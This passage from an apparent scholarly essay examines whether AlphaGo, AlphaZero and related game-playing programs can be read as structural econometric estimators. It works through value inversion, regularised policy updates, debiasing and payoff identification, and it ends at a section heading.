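Igami presents his reading partly as a response to the complaint that neural networks are black boxes, though he does not try to explain their inner workings. He regards a network as a flexible formula, like the curves economists fit when they do not want to assume a straight line. He says the formula has no economic meaning of its own, but the quantity it approximates can have one. If all players are alike and certain other assumptions hold, AlphaGo's imitation network estimates the average player's probability of choosing each move.

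He calls an output structurally interpretable if someone can say which quantity in a model of a decision maker it estimates. A user then knows that 70% describes the choices of a certain group of players, and which assumptions would make it informative about their values, but still does not know which stones on the board produced the 70%.

The softmax in the last layer is weaker support for this reading than it may seem. Igami takes it to imply that choice shocks follow the extreme-value distribution, but any list of positive probabilities is the softmax of its own logarithms. A flexible network with a softmax can therefore fit choices produced by any distribution of shocks, or by players who don't maximise anything. In Bonanza, the scores inside the formula are values from a search, so the logit assumption limits which choice probabilities the program can fit. The scores in AlphaGo's imitation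 network can take whatever values fit the data, so they measure how players value moves only if the economist's assumptions about the players are also true.

### How the value network learned

AlphaGo's developers wanted to win games, so they went beyond imitation. They started the reinforced policy as a copy of the imitation network and trained it over 10,000 rounds of 128 games each. Without any search, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program at the time. Igami notes that winning more often against certain opponents does not prove that a policy is closer to perfect play.

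Training the value network then required positions with known results. The human records contained plenty of positions but only 160,000 results, because all the positions from one game share the same result. When Silver and colleagues trained a value network on these records, it memorised the results instead of learning to evaluate new positions. Simulation let them generate as many independent games as their computing power allowed.

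Each training example came from a separate game. The program drew a number U at random between 1 and 450, and the imitation network chose the first U − 1 moves for both sides. The program then made one legal move completely at random, and the reinforced policy played both sides to the end. Only the position just after the random move and the game's final result went into the training set.

This closely resembles the simulation method of Hotz and colleagues, with the random move replacing the action that their analyst imposes at the start. AlphaGo's developers also simulated only one game per position and relied on the network to average over similar positions. Igami can fairly claim that the two groups arrived at the same way of computing values.

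The economists' second step has two further parts. One is the set of terms for future choice shocks, which AlphaGo's value network leaves out. Igami reasonably answers that the aim is to win, so a shock matters to the player only at the moment of choosing and adds nothing to the final payoff. In the notation used for Zurcher, the network estimates Q_r, which is the right part of the value to estimate if shocks are errors of judgement.

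The other part is the comparison with choice probabilities, in which an economist looks for the payoffs that make the simulated value differences match the log ratios of the estimated probabilities. AlphaGo's developers already knew the payoffs, so they didn't need this comparison, and AlphaGo's training doesn't include it. But it is the only part of the procedure that relies on people preferring more valuable actions. Simulation gives the correct value of any policy, including that of players who copy fashionable moves without thinking about winning. AlphaGo's value network could therefore forecast results very well even if the structural reading of the policy output were wrong.

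### Whose values the network estimates

In his introduction, Igami writes that the developers built the value network by forward simulation with the first-stage policy, meaning the imitation network. Later in the draft, he correctly describes the simulated games as games of the reinforced policy. The introduction is right about how most training positions arose, since the imitation network played the opening moves. But the reinforced policy produced the game results, which determine which policy's value the network estimates.

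Suppose that in some position, strong amateurs choose a simple move 60% of the time and a difficult attack 40% of the time. They win 60% of games after the simple move and 55% after the attack, which they often mishandle. The log ratio of the choice probabilities is 0.405 and the value difference is 0.05, so the scale of the choice shocks, σ, is 0.05/0.405, or about 0.12.

Now suppose that when the reinforced policy plays both sides, the same player wins 60% after the simple move and 70% after the attack. The value difference is then −0.10, and σ would have to be about −0.25. A scale can't be negative, so these values are inconsistent with the amateurs' choices under the formula. The amateurs chose sensibly given how they would have played on. The contradiction arises because the formula combines the amateurs' choice probabilities with the reinforced policy's values.

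AlphaGo's developers tried the combination in Igami's introduction. Silver and colleagues report that they also derived a value function from the imitation network's play, but AlphaGo performed better with the one from the reinforced policy. In another test, they valued each position by using the imitation network to play it to the end 100 times and averaging the results. This is almost exactly how an economist would do forward simulation with estimated choice probabilities.

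Igami also writes that the reinforced policy guided AlphaGo's search during matches, but according to Silver and colleagues, the imitation network did. They first rescaled its probabilities with a softmax temperature of 0.67. This multiplies every log probability ratio by the same factor, so it changes the implied value differences in the same way as changing σ.

The correction puts human choices closer to AlphaGo's actual play than Igami supposed. It also means that the two outputs used in the search described different players. The policy output predicted what strong online players would do, while the value output predicted the results of games between two copies of the reinforced policy. Anyone who read a 70/20 split as a value difference and checked it against AlphaGo's value output would run into the problem in the example.

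One component used in matches did estimate values entirely, or almost entirely, from human choices. For each new position in the search, AlphaGo gave equal weight to the value network and to the result of one fast game, in which the simple logit chose the moves for both sides. The logit had learned from human games, so these fast games amount to forward simulation with estimated choice probabilities, and Igami describes them that way. The correspondence is imperfect because the program also replayed moves that had done well in the search. The logit also predicted only 24.2% of human moves.

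### The long-careers counterfactual

Igami suggests an interpretation that might close the gap, which is to treat the reinforced policy as a counterfactual in which professional Go players live long enough to gain far more experience and improve their strategies. The amount of training fits this interpretation, since the policy learned in a day from 1.28 million games, and a person playing ten games a day would need about 350 years to play that many.

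The shogi program Ponanza, Bonanza's successor, was developed in a similar way. It began with weights estimated from professional games, and from 2014 its developer used self-play to look for stronger ones. In 2017 Ponanza beat Amahiko Satoh, who held one of the game's two most prestigious titles.

Economists would not object to a counterfactual as such, since Iskhakov, Rust and Schjerning (2020), in *Machine learning and structural econometrics*, call counterfactual prediction the key goal of structural econometrics. In a typical example, they predict how Zurcher would respond to a doubled engine price, and the costs estimated from his past decisions connect the prediction to him. But in AlphaGo, the payoff for winning was known from the start, and the reinforced policy took only its initial weights from the human games.

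Whether people with very long careers would come to play like the reinforced policy depends on how they learn, and a record of their choices at one level of skill doesn't show that. AlphaGo's update rule reinforced even the bad moves in won games and relied on a large number of games to cancel out the mistakes. Human players study, take advice and copy their rivals. If Silver and colleagues are right that people keep several promising moves in view while reinforcement learning settles on one, the two kinds of learning may also lead to different styles of play.

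An informal game against Fan Hui, the European champion, offers slight support for the counterfactual. AlphaGo's search predicted one reply, Fan Hui played another, and in his commentary afterwards he preferred the predicted move. This is a single move, and the prediction came from the full search, not from the reinforced policy alone. Records of players who improved over many years would be a better test. If their choices moved steadily towards those of the reinforced policy, that would be some evidence for the counterfactual.

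The counterfactual makes the value network easier to interpret, because its forecasts are then about players who began like strong humans and improved. But those forecasts are still not the values behind the human choices in the records, which the economists' method is meant to recover. Also, the longer the career, the more the policy improves and the less its human starting point may matter. We could learn about Go from a policy close to perfect play, but very little about human players.

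### From "equivalent" to "analogous"

Igami first circulated the paper in October 2017 and revised it in March 2018. In both versions, he called the construction of AlphaGo's value network "equivalent" to the simulation method of Hotz and colleagues. Newey (2018) still summarised AlphaGo as a neural-network version of the choice-probability approach in *Discussion of Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation*, presented that September.

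Igami is more cautious in the published article of 2020. In its abstract, he describes the imitation network as an estimate of choice probabilities "reminiscent of" Hotz and Miller's first step, and the construction of the value network as "analogous" to their simulation method. He also says he will explain both differences and similarities. His claims about the other two programs are not softened in the same way, and he still describes Deep Blue as a calibrated value function and Bonanza as a value function estimated by Rust's method.

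"Analogous" is the better word for the value network, because the developers and the economists both simulated play under a policy and averaged the results, but they evaluated different policies for different purposes. "Reminiscent" seems almost too weak for the imitation network, which estimates choice probabilities from recorded choices by maximum likelihood. The doubts about the imitation network concern what its probabilities imply about values.

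### Extending the reading to AlphaGo Zero

In the draft, Igami sets AlphaGo Zero aside because it uses no human data, which leaves an econometrician with no obvious subject to study. He approves of its single network for both outputs, on the grounds that policy and value each imply the other. A policy does imply its value, which anyone can find by playing the policy out, but deriving a policy from values also requires a rule for choosing, such as always taking the best move or following the logit formula with a known σ.

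He also suspects that much of AlphaGo Zero's extra strength came from its larger network, and that its success is therefore little evidence of how useful human data is. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because self-play also did better when the AlphaGo Zero team compared networks of the same design.

Rawat applies the two-step reading to AlphaGo Zero anyway. In discussing that program, he credits Igami's 2020 article with interpreting the architecture as a joint system in which the policy output estimates choice probabilities and the value output estimates the corresponding values, alongside forward simulation. The article's abstract names only the original AlphaGo, and Igami's draft had left out AlphaGo Zero, so Rawat seems to stretch Igami's claim.

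One advantage of extending the case to AlphaGo Zero is that its policy and value outputs, unlike AlphaGo's, describe the same player, because both are trained on the same search.

But that player is the program's own search. Its developers chose the payoff and wrote the rule for selecting moves, so an economist has no hidden preferences to recover. Rawat himself explains that the shared formula can mislead because the people in an economist's model only appear to choose at random, whereas a reinforcement-learning program actually randomises to explore. An economist who applied the inversion to AlphaGo Zero's move probabilities would be treating the program's exploration as choice shocks.

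## The case that a self-play policy records its training algorithm

The visit counts behind AlphaZero's policy output come from a fixed rule for choosing which move each simulation tries. This rule links the counts to the moves' values, so an observer who knows it doesn't need to assume a chooser with random tastes. Because the link differs from the logit formula, applying that formula to AlphaZero's percentages gives wrong value differences.

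### How visit counts settle

Let P(a) be the prior policy's probability for move a, n(a) the number of simulations that have started with that move, and N the total number of simulations. Each new simulation starts with the move that has the highest total

q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

where q(a) is the average evaluation of the positions reached through a so far, and c is a constant that the developers choose.

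*Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) illustrates this with two slot machines that each pay +1 or −1. One pays +1 with probability 0.6 and the other with 0.4, and the prior gives both 50%. The search soon chooses the better machine more often, but it keeps returning to the worse one because a machine's bonus grows while it goes unchosen. Over time, the two machines' totals of estimated value plus bonus get closer.

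If the totals become equal, the search policy follows by algebra. Let M be the number of legal moves, and define

π(a) = (1 + n(a)) / (M + N),  λ = c√N / (M + N)

Here π(a) is the move's share of the visits, with one extra visit per move to avoid dividing by zero. The bonus in the selection rule is then λP(a)/π(a). If α is the total that all the moves share, q(a) + λP(a)/π(a) = α, and so

π(a) = λP(a) / (α − q(a))

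The constant α is larger than every q(a), and only one such value makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, discovered that this formula is also the solution to an optimisation problem. Of all possible lists of probabilities y, it is the one that maximises

Σ y(a) q(a) − λ KL(P, y),  where KL(P, y) = Σ P(a) log[ P(a)/y(a) ]

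The first sum is the expected search value. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when y equals the prior and grows as the two differ more. The solution therefore balances a higher expected value against a penalty for differing from the prior.

The two descriptions agree. A small increase in y(a) changes the objective at the rate q(a) + λP(a)/y(a). At the maximum, this rate is the same for every move, since otherwise shifting probability to a move with a higher rate would improve the objective. This is the same condition of equal totals. Grill and colleagues also prove that each simulation goes to the move for which one more visit would raise the objective fastest. AlphaZero's developers had written the selection rule by hand, without this optimization problem in mind.

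Once the simulations outnumber the legal moves, further search lowers the weight λ, so the values count for more relative to the prior. With c = 1 and three legal moves, λ falls from 0.1 after about 94 simulations to 0.035 after 800. In a chess position with 30 legal moves and the same c, λ is 0.034 after 800 simulations.

### Recovering values takes two policies

Grill and colleagues use their result to improve AlphaZero and do not try to recover values from it. But the formula is easy to rearrange. Since q(a) = α − λP(a)/π(a), subtracting the same expression for another move removes α:

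q(a) − q(b) = λ [ P(b)/π(b) − P(a)/π(a) ]

Suppose the prior gives three moves 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the search policy gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and λ is 0.1. The ratios of prior to search probability are 0.714, 1.5 and 2. The first move's value therefore exceeds the second's by 0.1 × (1.5 − 0.714), or 0.079, and the third's by 0.129. The logit formula, applied to the search policy alone with σ = 0.1, gives 0.125 and 0.195. Under that formula, the first move's whole lead in probability counts as a difference in value, even though the prior already favoured that move before the search.

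The error can also reverse the order of the moves. If the prior had been 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the same search policy would mean that the first move had the lowest search value. The second move's value would be 0.104 higher than the first's, and the third's would be 0.079 higher. The first move would still get 70% of the visits, but only because its prior was 0.9.

So the information about values is in the change from the prior to the search policy. A move with a higher q always has a higher ratio of search probability to prior probability. In the original example, the first move's probability rises by 40%, the second's falls by a third and the third's falls by half. Ranking the moves by these changes gives the same order as ranking them by value.

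A worked example by Frankston and Howard lets us check the inversion. In a toy game, going left earns 1, and going right leads to a second choice with an estimated value of 1.98. Starting from a 50/50 prior, a search with 1,003 simulations gives a policy of 1.6% left and 98.4% right. Their λ is about 0.032, and the inversion returns a value gap of 0.97 from these rounded percentages, close to the true 0.98. The logit formula with σ = 0.1 returns 0.41.

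A different σ would fix that example, but not this one. On the two slot machines, with c = 1, the formula for π(a) gives the worse machine about 8.1% of the visits after 200 simulations and 0.9% after 20,000. The log ratio of the two shares almost doubles, from 2.4 to 4.7, though the machines haven't changed. Anyone who read the log ratio as a difference in value would conclude that the better machine had improved or the worse one had deteriorated.

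The inversion is useful because it shows that an observer would need both policies and λ to recover AlphaZero's search values from percentages. A trained network's policy output supplies only one policy. A program that runs the search doesn't need the inversion, because it can print q(a) for each move.

### When search no longer changes the policy

Suppose that training reaches a point at which the search returns the prior unchanged. Then π(a) = P(a), and the formula reduces to

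α − q(a) = λ

for every move with positive probability. All these moves must therefore have the same q. The policy may still be 70%, 20% and 10%, but the spread carries no information about value differences, because there are none.

On an empty Go board, the four standard corner points are mirror images of one another, so opening on any of them has the same value. If a network gives them probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the search evaluates the four moves equally, the search gives no grounds for changing those figures. The differences might come from the network's random starting weights or from early games that happened to go well. The logit formula with σ = 0.1 would estimate the value of the 40% corner as 0.139 higher than that of the 10% corner.

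Exact fixed points are rare because a softmax gives every legal move some probability, so all legal moves would need the same q. Where moves differ in value, the policy keeps changing until the worse ones have almost no probability. The table shows how the policy in the earlier example would change over three searches if the search values and λ stayed fixed and the network copied each search policy exactly before the next search.

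| Searches completed | Policy | Lead of first move over second in q | Lead according to the logit formula, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0%, 30.0%, 20.0% | 0.079 | 0.051 |
| 1 | 70.0%, 20.0%, 10.0% | 0.079 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 83.0%, 12.3%, 4.7% | 0.079 | 0.191 |
| 3 | 90.7%, 7.2%, 2.1% | 0.079 | 0.253 |

The lead calculated from the logit formula would keep growing as long as training continued. No value of σ gives the right answer in more than one row.

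If a finished network gives a move 7%, the policy output therefore doesn't show whether the move is exactly as good as the favourite or is worse and was still losing probability when training stopped. Moves that are only slightly worse are especially likely to retain some probability. With λ = 0.034 and one move already dominant, a search cuts the probability of a move that is worse by 0.1 by about 75%, but that of a move worse by 0.01 by only 23%.

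### Departures from the formula in real programs

Visit counts match the formula only approximately. Grill and colleagues prove that if the exact solution stays constant during a search, every move's visit share is within (M − 1)/(M + N) of it. For M = 30 legal moves and N = 800 simulations, this is 3.5 percentage points. For the first move of a Go game, with 362 legal moves and 1,600 simulations, it is 18 points. These are worst cases, but even a small error matters for a rarely visited move, because the inversion divides by its visit share.

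The exact solution also changes. When a simulation finds a strong continuation, q changes at once, but the visit share may take many more simulations to catch up. With few simulations, the shares are also coarse (five simulations can only produce multiples of 20%), and many moves get no visits.

Grill and colleagues tested the effect of this difference in MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns a model of its environment instead of using the rules. They replaced the visit shares with the exact solution in search, play and training. In the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*, which has at most 18 actions, the exact version did much better with five simulations per move, and most of the gain came from using it as the training target. With about 24 or more simulations, the two versions performed similarly. Visit counts thus seem to approximate the formula fairly well only when simulations outnumber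 actions.

Short searches also complicate the fixed-point result. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) warns that they may mostly repeat the network's prior. If a search with ten simulations returns a distribution close to the prior, the moves may be equally good, or the search may have been too short to tell them apart.

The noise that AlphaZero adds to the root prior in training causes a different error, because the search starts from a noisy prior that an observer can't read from the finished network. Suppose noise makes up a quarter of the root prior and favours the third move, changing the prior from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.4, 0.25 and 0.35. If the search policy is again 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the third move is worse than the first by 0.293. An observer who used the network's prior without the noise would calculate a difference of 0.129.

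The temperature τ also matters because the inversion applies to the visit shares before the program raises them to the power 1/τ. If τ was 0.5, search probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 came from visit shares of about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. These shares are so close to the prior that the first move's leads shrink to 0.012 and 0.006. The second move also drops to third place.

Even the unit of value can change from one position to the next. Before applying the selection rule, Grill and colleagues rescale q so that the lowest value in the current search tree is 0 and the highest is 1. A gap of 0.079 is then 7.9% of the range in that tree. On the original scale, this gap is 0.063 in a sharp position where values run from −0.3 to 0.5, and 0.004 in a quiet position with a range of 0.05.

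The network uses a single set of weights for all positions and learns from many searches that started from different earlier priors. Its 70% is therefore a kind of average over these searches and over positions that it treats as similar. This averaging removes some of the noise, but it also means that the 70% cannot be traced to a particular P, π and λ.

### Training with an entropy bonus

Some training rules do make the logit inversion valid. Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, train a program called KLENT on board games without any search. It has one output for the policy and another for the value of every move, Q(a). Each update chooses the new policy that maximises

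expected Q − κ KL(new, old) + σ × entropy of the new policy

The KL term keeps each change small, and the entropy term rewards spreading probability over several moves. (Ota and colleagues write α for the entropy weight. It is σ here because it plays the same part as the scale of the choice shocks.) The two policies in the KL term are in the opposite order from AlphaZero's, which changes the solution to

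p_new(a) ∝ exp{ [Q(a) + κ log p_old(a)] / (σ + κ) }

When the policy stops changing, p_new equals p_old and the κ terms cancel. What remains is

σ log[ p(a)/p(b) ] = Q(a) − Q(b)

which is the economists' inversion. The old policy has dropped out, so the final percentages no longer depend on where training began. Four equally good corner points would end up at equal probabilities, whatever the network's starting preference.

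The scale is also known, because Ota and colleagues set σ to 0.03 in all their games. Q in this program is the expected result of the game, with no bonus for the entropy of later moves, so a difference in Q can be read directly in terms of wins and losses.

Ota and colleagues prove that in games of limited length the policy converges to one that satisfies this equation. The proof works backwards from the end of the game, where the results are fixed. Once the values of the last positions are right, the policy there settles, then the values one move earlier, and so on. In a small counting game with seven states and two actions, the learned policy and values matched the theory after 2,000 episodes, and the states near the end settled first.

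Before the policy converges, the logit inversion gives value differences on the wrong scale. Ota and colleagues set κ to 0.1. If a policy starts with equal probabilities and Q stays fixed, the inversion recovers only 23% of the true value difference after one update and 93% after ten. In some games, the policies may never converge. In matching pennies, where two players choose heads or tails at the same time, the policies converge with σ = 0.5 and κ = 1 but cycle with σ = 0.3 and κ = 1. This problem does not arise in Go and chess because the players take turns.

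KLENT also plays well. Averaged over Hex, Othello and small versions of shogi, chess and Go, it reached a 50% win rate against fixed opponents with 75 million simulator evaluations, while the best search-based program in the comparison needed 300 million. A strong self-play program can therefore have a policy with a valid logit inversion, if its developers choose a suitable training rule.

Even so, the entropy weight in KLENT is a setting that keeps the program exploring, not a measure of anyone's tastes. Doubling it would halve every log ratio for given values of Q. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why people would care about the entropy of their own choices, although they mention a model in which entropy measures the cost of gathering information.

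### Updates that add up

Setting σ to zero in KLENT's rule removes the entropy bonus and leaves only the KL term. Each update then multiplies the old probability by exp(Q(a)/κ), before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The log ratio between two moves changes by the current value difference divided by κ:

log[ p_new(a)/p_new(b) ] = log[ p_old(a)/p_old(b) ] + [Q(a) − Q(b)]/κ

After many updates, the log ratio is its starting value plus the sum of all the past value differences, each divided by κ. Suppose κ is 0.1 and one move's value exceeds another's by 0.079 at every update. If the two moves start with equal probabilities, the odds in favor of the higher-valued move are about 2.2 to 1 after one update and 2,700 to 1 after ten, even though the value difference has not changed.

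The sum can also have the wrong sign. If move a's estimated value is 0.05 above move b's for 20 updates and then 0.05 below it for the next 10, the log ratio is still 5. The policy gives a about 148 times the probability of b, even though b now has the higher estimated value. This could easily happen in self-play, because the value of a move depends on how the opponent replies, and the opponent is also learning. For example, an opening trap may win many games until the program learns to avoid it.

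For comparison, Ota and colleagues trained a version without the entropy term, and it did worse in all five games. In Animal Shogi, a small children's version of shogi, the entropy of its policy quickly fell almost to zero, so it nearly always played the same move in a given position. Its win rate rose to 75% and then declined.

Under AlphaZero's rule, earlier searches also continue to affect the policy, as the earlier table shows, though the penalty takes a different form. Its log ratios also grow with each search as long as one move keeps a higher value. Under the KL-only rule, an observer who had saved the network after every update could recover each value difference by subtracting each log ratio from the next, but the final policy alone gives only the running total.

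### Gumbel AlphaZero and other search rules

Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, changed AlphaZero's search because its visit counts can make a policy worse. In one of their examples, three moves have prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and values of 0, 0 and 1. A search with two simulations that tries the two most probable moves misses the third, so it chooses a move with value 0, while sampling from the prior gives an average value of 0.2.

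Their program, Gumbel AlphaZero, chooses which moves to search by adding a random draw to the logarithm of each move's prior probability and taking the moves with the highest totals. The draws come from the Gumbel distribution, the same one that economists use for choice shocks. The resemblance is tempting, but the shocks here are random numbers that the program generates to decide what to examine. They don't enter the formula for the training target, which is

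π(a) ∝ P(a) exp( k q(a) ),  k = 50 + visits to the most visited move

in the version for board games. The value differences are therefore

q(a) − q(b) = (1/k) · { log[ π(a)/π(b) ] − log[ P(a)/P(b) ] }

The observer again needs the prior. If the target equals the prior, the searched moves all have the same q, as in AlphaZero. For moves the search never visits, the program fills in an estimate of the value of the whole position, so inverting the target for one of those moves returns that estimate, not an evaluation of the move.

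The change greatly improved learning with short searches. In 9 × 9 Go, MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with two. On the full board, with 400 simulations per move, the Gumbel version was at least as strong as MuZero.

Other rules lead to different inversions. Grill and colleagues show that UCT, an older search rule, fits the same framework once it includes a prior, but with a different measure of distance between the two policies. The table applies several rules to a prior of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a search policy or training target of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

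| Rule | Setting | Lead over second move | Lead over third move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit formula, ignoring the prior | σ = 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.195 |
| AlphaZero | λ = 0.1 | 0.079 | 0.129 |
| One KL-only update, as in KLENT without entropy | κ = 0.1 | 0.074 | 0.103 |
| UCT with a prior | weight 0.1 | 0.038 | 0.057 |
| Gumbel AlphaZero | 100 visits to the most visited move | 0.005 | 0.007 |

The leads in the last row are less than a tenth of AlphaZero's, mostly because k is 150, whereas a λ of 0.1 corresponds to a multiplier of about 10. Small value differences therefore change Gumbel AlphaZero's target a lot.

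The rules in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Weichart, 2025) also use variance, giving a larger bonus to moves with more variable evaluations. If two moves have the same prior and share of visits, the one with more variable evaluations must have the lower average value, since its larger bonus made up the difference. An observer would need to know the variance for each move as well as both policies and the weights. Weichart reports that these rules matched or beat the standard ones across his benchmarks, so developers have a practical reason to adopt them.

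Developers are still changing the update rule. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) tests new ways of turning values into a policy in Gumbel AlphaZero, using visit counts to estimate how uncertain each value is. Frankston and Howard no longer use visit counts as a training target. Their program divides its simulations according to the prior, then computes the exact solution of Grill and colleagues' problem at every position in the tree, working from the end of each line back to the root. In Connect Four, Dots and Boxes and Othello, networks trained this way matched the quality of networks trained with ordinary search in about a third of the time. The inversion is exact for these training targets on the moves the program has searched, but it still requires the prior and λ.

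An economist could fairly call all of these structural models too. A decision maker who maximises value minus a penalty for leaving the prior could be a person with a habit, and λ would measure how hard the habit is to break. Such a model might describe some human players better than independent choice shocks do. But for AlphaZero, the habit corresponds to the previous network, λ falls when the search runs more simulations, and the values are averages of the program's own evaluations. To estimate that model, an analyst would need records of successive priors and searches, as well as the final percentages.

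## The case that predicting moves does not identify values

A network trained on human games avoids the problems of self-play, because its percentages estimate how often people choose each move. But values calculated from those percentages can still be wrong. The estimates may contain errors that barely affect prediction but distort the values. Even exact choice probabilities fit many different payoffs, so they may not determine the values.

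### Why good predictions can give bad estimates

In his 2018 discussion of Igami's paper, Newey granted that machine-learning methods are good at prediction, but he doubted that this makes them good at estimating the quantities economists want. "Good predictions are biased", he wrote, and the bias can affect later estimates and lead to bad confidence intervals.

The bias comes from regularisation, the set of methods that stop a model from fitting its data too closely. Most Go positions occur only once in the records, so a network that reproduced every record exactly would predict new games badly. Regularisation pulls each estimate towards what is typical of similar positions. This introduces a small systematic error but removes a larger random one, so predictions improve.

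Suppose players choose three moves with probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and regularisation shifts each estimate a tenth of the way towards one third. The estimates become 0.663, 0.213 and 0.123. The network still ranks the moves correctly, and its top choice matches the player's move as often as before. But the log ratio of the first move's probability to the third's falls from 1.95 to 1.68. With σ = 0.1, the implied value difference falls from 0.195 to 0.168.

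More data of the same kind may not help. If each log ratio also has a random error of about 0.5, averaging over 10,000 independent positions reduces that error to 0.005. The bias of 0.26 remains because it has the same sign in every position. The resulting 95% confidence interval is only 0.02 wide, but its centre is 0.26 from the true value.

Newey showed a simulation by Chernozhukov and colleagues in which this happens. They used a random forest, a standard machine-learning method, to account for 20 background variables, and estimated the effect of one further variable from 500 observations. The estimates clustered well above the true effect, even though the relationship the forest had to learn was smooth and simple. Debiased estimates from the same simulated data clustered around the true effect.

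### How debiasing works

To debias an estimate, the analyst works out how strongly it depends on each first-step probability. The analyst then uses data that the first step did not use to measure how far those probabilities are off on average, and corrects the estimate accordingly.

A small error in a probability p changes its logarithm by roughly the error divided by p. Suppose that, in the example, players in a separate set of games choose the third move 10% of the time, where the network predicted 12.3%. The correction to that logarithm is (0.100 − 0.123)/0.123, or about −0.19. The same calculation for the first move gives about +0.06. Applying both corrections gives a log ratio of 1.93, which reduces the error from 0.26 to 0.02.

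Newey was surprised that AlphaGo did so well without explicit correction, and thought its training might include some implicit debiasing. He suggested that the developers might have used a richer model than prediction alone required, which would reduce the pull towards typical values. He also suggested that a first step can correct itself if it maximises the same objective as the final step. The second suggestion doesn't fit AlphaGo well, since the imitation network maximised the likelihood of human moves and the final step aimed to win.

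A simpler explanation is that AlphaGo never calculated values from its probabilities, which is where the bias would do harm. It used the probabilities to choose which moves to examine first, and it got the values from simulated games. If the network underrated a good move, the search only took longer to find it.

One of the economists' methods, the repeated two-step procedure of Aguirregabiria and Mira, does correct itself. A decision maker who is already choosing optimally loses very little from a small change in policy. In the three-move example, replacing the true probabilities with the regularised ones lowers the value of the position, counting choice shocks, by only 0.0004, but changes the gap between the first and third moves by 0.026. As Rawat and Rust explain, Aguirregabiria and Mira use this property of optimal choice to show that, in large samples, noise in the first step does not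 affect their estimates of payoffs.

Newer estimators build the correction in deliberately. Adusumilli and Eckardt add a third stage, which modifies the equations for the payoffs so that small errors in the earlier stages cancel out. Their method assumes that the payoff is a weighted sum of known quantities. Van der Laan and colleagues drop that assumption and use flexible machine-learning methods to estimate both the choice probabilities and the transitions. They prove that their confidence intervals are valid in large samples if the first-step estimates improve quickly enough with more data.

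These methods largely meet Newey's statistical objection. He did not object to Igami's interpretation itself, which he called "excellent" and thought promising for other economic problems with very many states. More speculatively, he asked whether structural methods that produce superhuman play are "too good" to be models of how people behave. For AlphaGo, this worry applies mainly to the reinforced policy and the search, because the imitation network was trained only to predict human moves.

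### Many payoffs fit the same choices

Now suppose that debiasing has worked perfectly and the analyst knows every choice probability exactly. A bus model with 90 mileage categories and two actions has 90 independent choice probabilities, because the chances of replacing and keeping an engine add up to 1 at each mileage. It has 180 unknown payoffs, one for each action at each mileage. Even an analyst who knows the discount factor and the transitions therefore has twice as many unknowns as equations. If the analyst also has to infer what Zurcher believed about future mileage, that adds about 16,000 unknowns. (Rawat and Rust, who make the general comparison, write of "more equations than unknowns", but their own count shows the reverse.)

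One set of payoffs fits any behaviour at all. Let the payoff of each action be

r(s,a) = σ log p(a|s)

The expected total from the best action, W(s), is then zero in every state. To check this, suppose that it is zero in all later states. Q(s,a) is then just the payoff, and

W(s) = σ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/σ) = σ log Σ_a p(a|s) = σ log 1 = 0

If we set each option's value to the logarithm of its choice probability, the logit formula returns the same probabilities. The model then uses values inferred from people's choices to explain those same choices. It fits a grandmaster's moves, a beginner's moves and AlphaZero's visit counts equally well, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the chooser values anything.

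These payoffs belong to a much larger family. Ng and colleagues described it in 1999 under the name potential-based reward shaping. Take any function h(s) that attaches a number to each state, and define new payoffs

r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + β E[ h(s′) ] − h(s)

The decision maker receives h on entering a state and loses the same amount on leaving. Over a whole sequence of decisions these amounts cancel, except for the one at the start, which the decision maker cannot change, so the new payoffs lead to the same choices as the old ones. Van der Laan and colleagues also note that, with the transitions, discount factor and σ fixed, any two sets of payoffs that lead to the same behaviour differ only by an adjustment of this kind. The log-probability payoffs are the case where h is W.

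### When the difference matters

A chess player chooses between a sharp opening, which leads to a tactical middlegame, and a quiet opening, which leads to a positional one. The player picks the sharp opening 73% of the time. With σ = 0.1, the difference in value between the two openings is 0.1. For simplicity, the example has no discounting and no choice shocks after the opening.

Three different explanations predict that the player will choose the sharp opening 73% of the time. In the first, the player cares only about results and wins 60% of tactical middlegames but 50% of positional ones. In the second, the player wins half of each but enjoys the sharp opening enough to add 0.1 to its payoff. The third uses the log-probability payoffs, which amount to a habit.

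Then someone finds a reply that turns the sharp opening into the positional middlegame.

| Explanation | Payoffs from choosing the sharp and quiet openings | Values of the tactical and positional middlegames | Sharp opening before | Sharp opening after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results | 0 and 0 | 0.60 and 0.50 | 73% | 50% |
| Taste | 0.10 and 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 73% | 73% |
| Habit | −0.03 and −0.13 | 0 and 0 | 73% | 73% |

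The player who cares about results no longer has a reason to prefer the sharp opening, but the player who enjoys it still does. The habit explanation predicts no change however the transitions change, because W stays at zero. Its forecast is therefore the same as that of a reduced-form model in which people carry on as before.

Rawat and Rust describe an example of this problem from Fu and colleagues, who used a simulated four-legged ant. One learning method mixed the effects of the ant's body into the reward it inferred, and when the researchers disabled two of the legs, the ant failed completely. Another method was designed to separate the reward from the transitions, and with the reward it inferred, the ant developed a new crawling gait. The proof that this separation works requires deterministic transitions and a reward that depends only on the state, and most economic problems meet neither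 condition.

Data from a second environment can also help. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the same decision maker under two sufficiently different sets of transitions identifies the payoffs up to a constant. In the chess example, games played after the new reply appeared would distinguish the results explanation from the other two.

### Anchor actions and their cost

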